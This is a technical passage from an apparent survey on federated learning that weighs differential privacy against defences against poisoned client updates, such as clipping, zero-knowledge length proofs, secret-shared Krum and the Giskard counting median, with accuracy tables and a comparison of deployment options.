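The sum and the finished model can still reveal something about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. An algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *Q*,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in Q]+\delta .$$

Suppose a server asks phones whether their users have typed "ward", and each phone gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who typed the word as from someone who didn't, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. A single answer reveals little, but the server can still accurately estimate the share of users who typed the word from a million answers. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 2.7 at ε = 1, about 22,000 at ε = 10 and about 10⁴³ at ε = 100, so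 ε = 100 guarantees almost no privacy.

Item-level privacy protects one record, and user-level privacy protects a client's whole dataset. With local noise, each client adds noise to its update before sending it. With central noise, a trusted server adds noise after combining the updates.

### Clipping limits attackers, but noise hides them

The amount of noise needed for privacy depends on how much one record or client can change the result. Private training therefore usually clips gradients to a maximum length *C*. This is the same operation as norm bounding, so it also limits a poisoned update. But an attacker may skip the clipping if it happens on the client, as in the algorithm from *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026). In that case, the server has to clip again or obtain proof that the client did.

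Local noise can make a limit on message length nearly useless. Suppose 49 honest clients send the same update of length 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a million parameters. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, so a limit that leaves honest messages intact has to be about 100. An attacker, as the 50th client, can then send a message of length 100 in one chosen direction and move the average by 2. The honest updates together move it by only 0.98, since their noise points in random directions and mostly cancels.

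Client momentum averages out some of the privacy noise, but the noise needed for a fixed ε and δ grows with the square root of the number of training rounds.

With central noise, the server can see and compare the individual updates before it adds the noise. But robust rules may need more noise than plain averaging. Changing one client's data moves the average of *n* updates clipped to norm *C* by at most 2*C*/*n*, but the same change could make Krum select a different client, which can move the result by 2*C*. Xiang and colleagues address this by having the server blend each client's message with the previous published result before aggregation. With a weight of 0.9 on the previous result, differences between clients shrink to a tenth of their original size, so one client's data can change the result less.

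Paired noise can bring accuracy close to that of central noise, which a trusted server adds, without needing such a server. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025), pairs of clients add large noise terms that cancel in the sum, plus smaller independent noise that remains. The server filters the noisy updates with CAF, a rule that repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and lowers the weight of clients whose updates lie far out along it. When CAF lowers one client's weight, that client's noise no longer fully cancels its partners' noise. The accuracy guarantee is close to that of central noise only when few clients are malicious.

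To measure how much each protection reduces accuracy, an operator needs one run with privacy alone and one with robustness alone. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* includes both, as well as runs with plain averaging and with the two protections combined.

### A lower bound on the joint cost

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that the honest clients' excess loss in the worst case is at least of the order of

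$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of parameters, *m* is the number of records per client, and *G*² limits the variance between honest clients' gradients. The term with *d* is the cost of privacy alone, and the term with *G*² is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra cost of having both. Doubling the records per client cuts both privacy terms to a quarter but doesn't reduce the *G*² term.

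The bound assumes that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the data, so clients must add noise locally. It applies to item-level privacy when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. The proof also requires ε to be very small, at most about 0.007 with 100 clients holding 1,000 records each, which is far stricter than the settings in the experiments below. Another proof technique removes this condition but gives a weaker bound.

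Only some rules keep the extra accuracy loss to *f*/*d* times the loss from privacy alone, which looks negligible for a model with millions of parameters. For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the known upper bound on the extra loss is *d* times as large, or *f* times the loss from privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues match the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, with a rule that tries every group of *n* − *f* clients and averages the group whose maximum variance in any direction is smallest. With 50 clients and *f* = 10, there are about 10 billion groups to try.

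Their matching result also assumes that gradients have a maximum length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that this assumption fails even for simple quadratic losses, and proposes an algorithm that avoids it by combining clipping with two forms of momentum.

For user-level privacy with a trusted server, Xiang and colleagues proved a different bound, in which attackers multiply the error due to privacy by 1 + *f*/*n*. That factor is always below 1.5, and the bound omits constant factors, so it gives little information about the size of the increase. Having more records per client doesn't lower the bound, because the noise has to hide each client's entire dataset.

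### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

A server can enforce a length limit without seeing the updates. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sends an encrypted update with a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. The server rejects updates without a valid proof and learns only the sum of the rest. With a limit of 10 in the earlier example, the server would reject client C's update of 60. C could send at most 10, which would reduce the average from 22.7 to 6, closer to the honest clients' mean of 4.

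The proofs grow only logarithmically with the number of values they cover, which helps with large models. They can't stop an attacker whose update is short but points in a harmful direction, and *RoFL* acknowledges that some attacks still work. Honest clients also have to shorten long updates themselves. The server doesn't see the lengths, so setting the limit at each round's median length would take another private calculation.

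Another compromise is to use secure aggregation within small random groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SHARE, that works this way. As with bucketing, one attacker contaminates a whole group. Using smaller groups lets the system tolerate more attackers but hides each client among fewer others.

### Comparing updates without revealing them

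Multi-party computation lets clients calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. It often uses secret sharing. To share the number 5, for example, a client can pick a random line that equals 5 at *x* = 0, such as 5 + 3*x*, and give one client the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 8, and another the value at *x* = 2, which is 11. Either value alone reveals nothing about the 5, but together they determine the line and therefore the 5.

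Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, use this to run nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or Multi-Krum:

1. Each client rounds its gradient to a fixed set of values and sends every other client a share of it. A check detects inconsistent shares.
2. The clients use their shares to compute shares of the distance between every pair of gradients.
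3. The server reconstructs the distances and finds each client's *n* − *f* nearest neighbours.
4. The server retrieves the sum of each group of neighbours, hidden by a random mask that only the clients know. The retrieval method also hides from the clients who the neighbours are.
5. The server sends back shares of the masked sums, and the clients remove the masks.
6. The clients compute the distances between the mixed gradients, and the server uses them to choose which to keep.
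7. The clients send shares from which the server recovers only the final result.

The server therefore learns the result and all the distances, but no individual gradient. The clients learn whose mixed gradients the server chose, though another private retrieval could hide this. If up to *z* clients pool what they know, the protocol requires *n* > 3*f* and *n* > 2(*z* + *f*). With one attacker and one curious member, a group of hospitals needs at least five members.

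Egger and Bitar tested the method on MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). These are average peak accuracies over five runs:

| Attack | Krum | Krum after mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| IPM | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Sign flipping | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
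| Label flipping | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

The Multi-Krum column also represents two earlier private schemes, BREA and ByzSecAgg, which use that rule without mixing. With both rules, mixing raises accuracy most against IPM, but accuracy under IPM and sign flipping remains low, between 52% and 62%. The comparison has no runs with plain averaging or without an attack, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the defence saves under attack or loses when there is none.

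Each client's communication grows with *dn*², compared with *dn* for BREA, so with 40 clients it is roughly 40 times as much. To reduce it, Egger and Bitar replace full gradients with zero-order estimates. Each client measures its loss slightly to either side of the current model along a few random directions, and reports one slope per direction. Clients don't need to send the directions, because they all use the same ones. On MNIST, 64 slopes replaced 7,840 gradient values, and accuracy after mixing stayed within about five points of the results above.

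Egger and Bitar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences in the SST-2 dataset. Three of the 15 clients were Byzantine and used ALIE, and the data were again very uneven. Training ran for 20,000 rounds. Each client sent five slopes per round, which cut the size of its update by a factor of 71 million. They report that private Krum and Multi-Krum both reached state-of-the-art accuracy, but they show the results only as curves averaged over three runs. Adding mixing to Multi-Krum helped less in fine-tuning than on MNIST. This is promising evidence that private comparison can work for language models, but it covers only one attack, and Covenant-72B has about 200 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large.

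The distances also reveal more when updates are short. If each client sends five numbers, a server that knew six clients' updates could usually calculate everyone else's from the distances, but it would learn much less if each client sent millions. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server doesn't collude with any client.

### Finding a median by counting

Sorting encrypted values takes a lot of computation, so Touat and colleagues find the median by counting instead. Their protocol, Giskard, has no server. For each parameter, the clients start with a range of possible values and count how many of their own values are at or below its midpoint. If a majority are, they keep the lower half, and otherwise they keep the upper half.

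Suppose six honest clients have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2, and an attacker always answers "below":

| Step | Midpoint | Clients at or below | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 7 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 of 7 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 of 7 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 of 7 | 0.5 to 1 |

After eight steps the range is 0.97 to 1.0, and its midpoint is close to the median of 1.0. Each client submits a secret-shared 0 or 1, and the protocol replaces anything else with 0, so an attacker can change a count by at most one.

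Giskard arranges small committees of clients in a tree. The committees check the answers and pass secret-shared totals upwards, and the top committee adds noise and reveals only the noisy count. Giskard tolerates Byzantine clients as long as they make up less than a quarter of all clients.

Touat and colleagues tested the counting median without encryption, using 100 clients. They made 25 of them Byzantine, just over the protocol's limit. The table gives the lower of the peak accuracies under IPM and ALIE:

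| Dirichlet parameter | MNIST: Giskard | MNIST: CAF | Fashion-MNIST: Giskard | Fashion-MNIST: CAF | CIFAR-10: Giskard | CIFAR-10: CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very uneven) | 18% | 97% | 15% | 74% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 98% | 58% | 78% | 17% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 98% | 67% | 79% | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 59% |
| 100 (nearly even) | 97% | 99% | 77% | 82% | 48% | 70% |

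Giskard does well on MNIST unless the data are very uneven, but on CIFAR-10 it is unreliable at every level of unevenness. The attackers in this test saw all the honest updates, which the real protocol would hide. CAF is more accurate throughout, but it calculates variance repeatedly, which is impractical under multi-party computation.

The ranking of defences can reverse when clients need differential privacy. In a simulation on the handwriting dataset EMNIST with 11,850 clients, 24% of them Byzantine, Giskard had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under the IPM attack at ε = 100, it reached 63.1%, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for the median, both with local noise. Under sign flipping at ε = 10, Giskard stayed near 91%, about 56 percentage points above both alternatives. These results support adding noise after aggregation, although neither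 value of ε gives strong formal privacy.

The noise becomes a problem in large models because every count uses up some of the privacy budget. Training a model with a million parameters for 100 rounds, with ten search steps per round, requires a billion counts. Keeping ε at about 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 22,000 in each count, by the formula in Touat and colleagues. That much noise is tolerable with a million clients, but it would make the counts useless with 11,850.

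Communication is a more immediate obstacle. Touat and colleagues calculated that with 10% of clients Byzantine, the busiest client would send and receive 392 GB if there were 1,000 clients, and 1.99 TB if there were a million. These figures are for ten search steps on a single parameter, and the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For the 7,840-parameter MNIST model in Egger and Bitar's test, the busiest of 1,000 clients would have to transfer about 3 petabytes in one training round, which would take more than nine months at one gigabit per second. Giskard reduces the busiest client's load by up to 722 times compared with using one committee for everything, but the load is still far too high for training neural networks.

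### Choosing how much the server may see

The next table lists the defences that remain possible at each level of secrecy. The accuracies come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The FLPoison figures are averages over eight attacks, measured on unevenly distributed MNIST data with single training steps.

| What the server can see | Possible defence | Accuracy under attack |
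|---|---|---|
| Every update | Any rule | 88.3% with FLTrust in FLPoison |
| Every update, with local noise | Any rule, but weakened | 10–16% on EMNIST under IPM at ε = 100 |
| Averages of small groups | A robust rule on the averages | 42.8% on MNIST for the median with pairs, the worst of five attacks |
| Distances and the final result | Krum or Multi-Krum after mixing | 52–90% on MNIST, depending on the attack |
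| The sum, with proofs of length | Norm bounding | 61.8% in FLPoison, without encryption |
| Only the sum | None | 47.0% with plain averaging in FLPoison |
| Noisy counts, with no server | Median by counting | 18–97% on MNIST, depending on heterogeneity |

For phones, secure aggregation with proofs of length is the most practical combination, since attackers are likely to be rare and norm bounding did not reduce accuracy without an attack in the 2021 CIFAR10 comparison. A group of at least five hospitals could consider private mixing if it accepts that the server will learn the distances. If the hospitals trust the server, the server can instead compare their updates directly and add noise afterwards, which allows any aggregation rule to be used.

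Open training runs on public text don't need to hide updates to protect the data, so validators can score each update, as they do for Covenant-72B. Secure aggregation would prevent this scoring because it hides individual updates.
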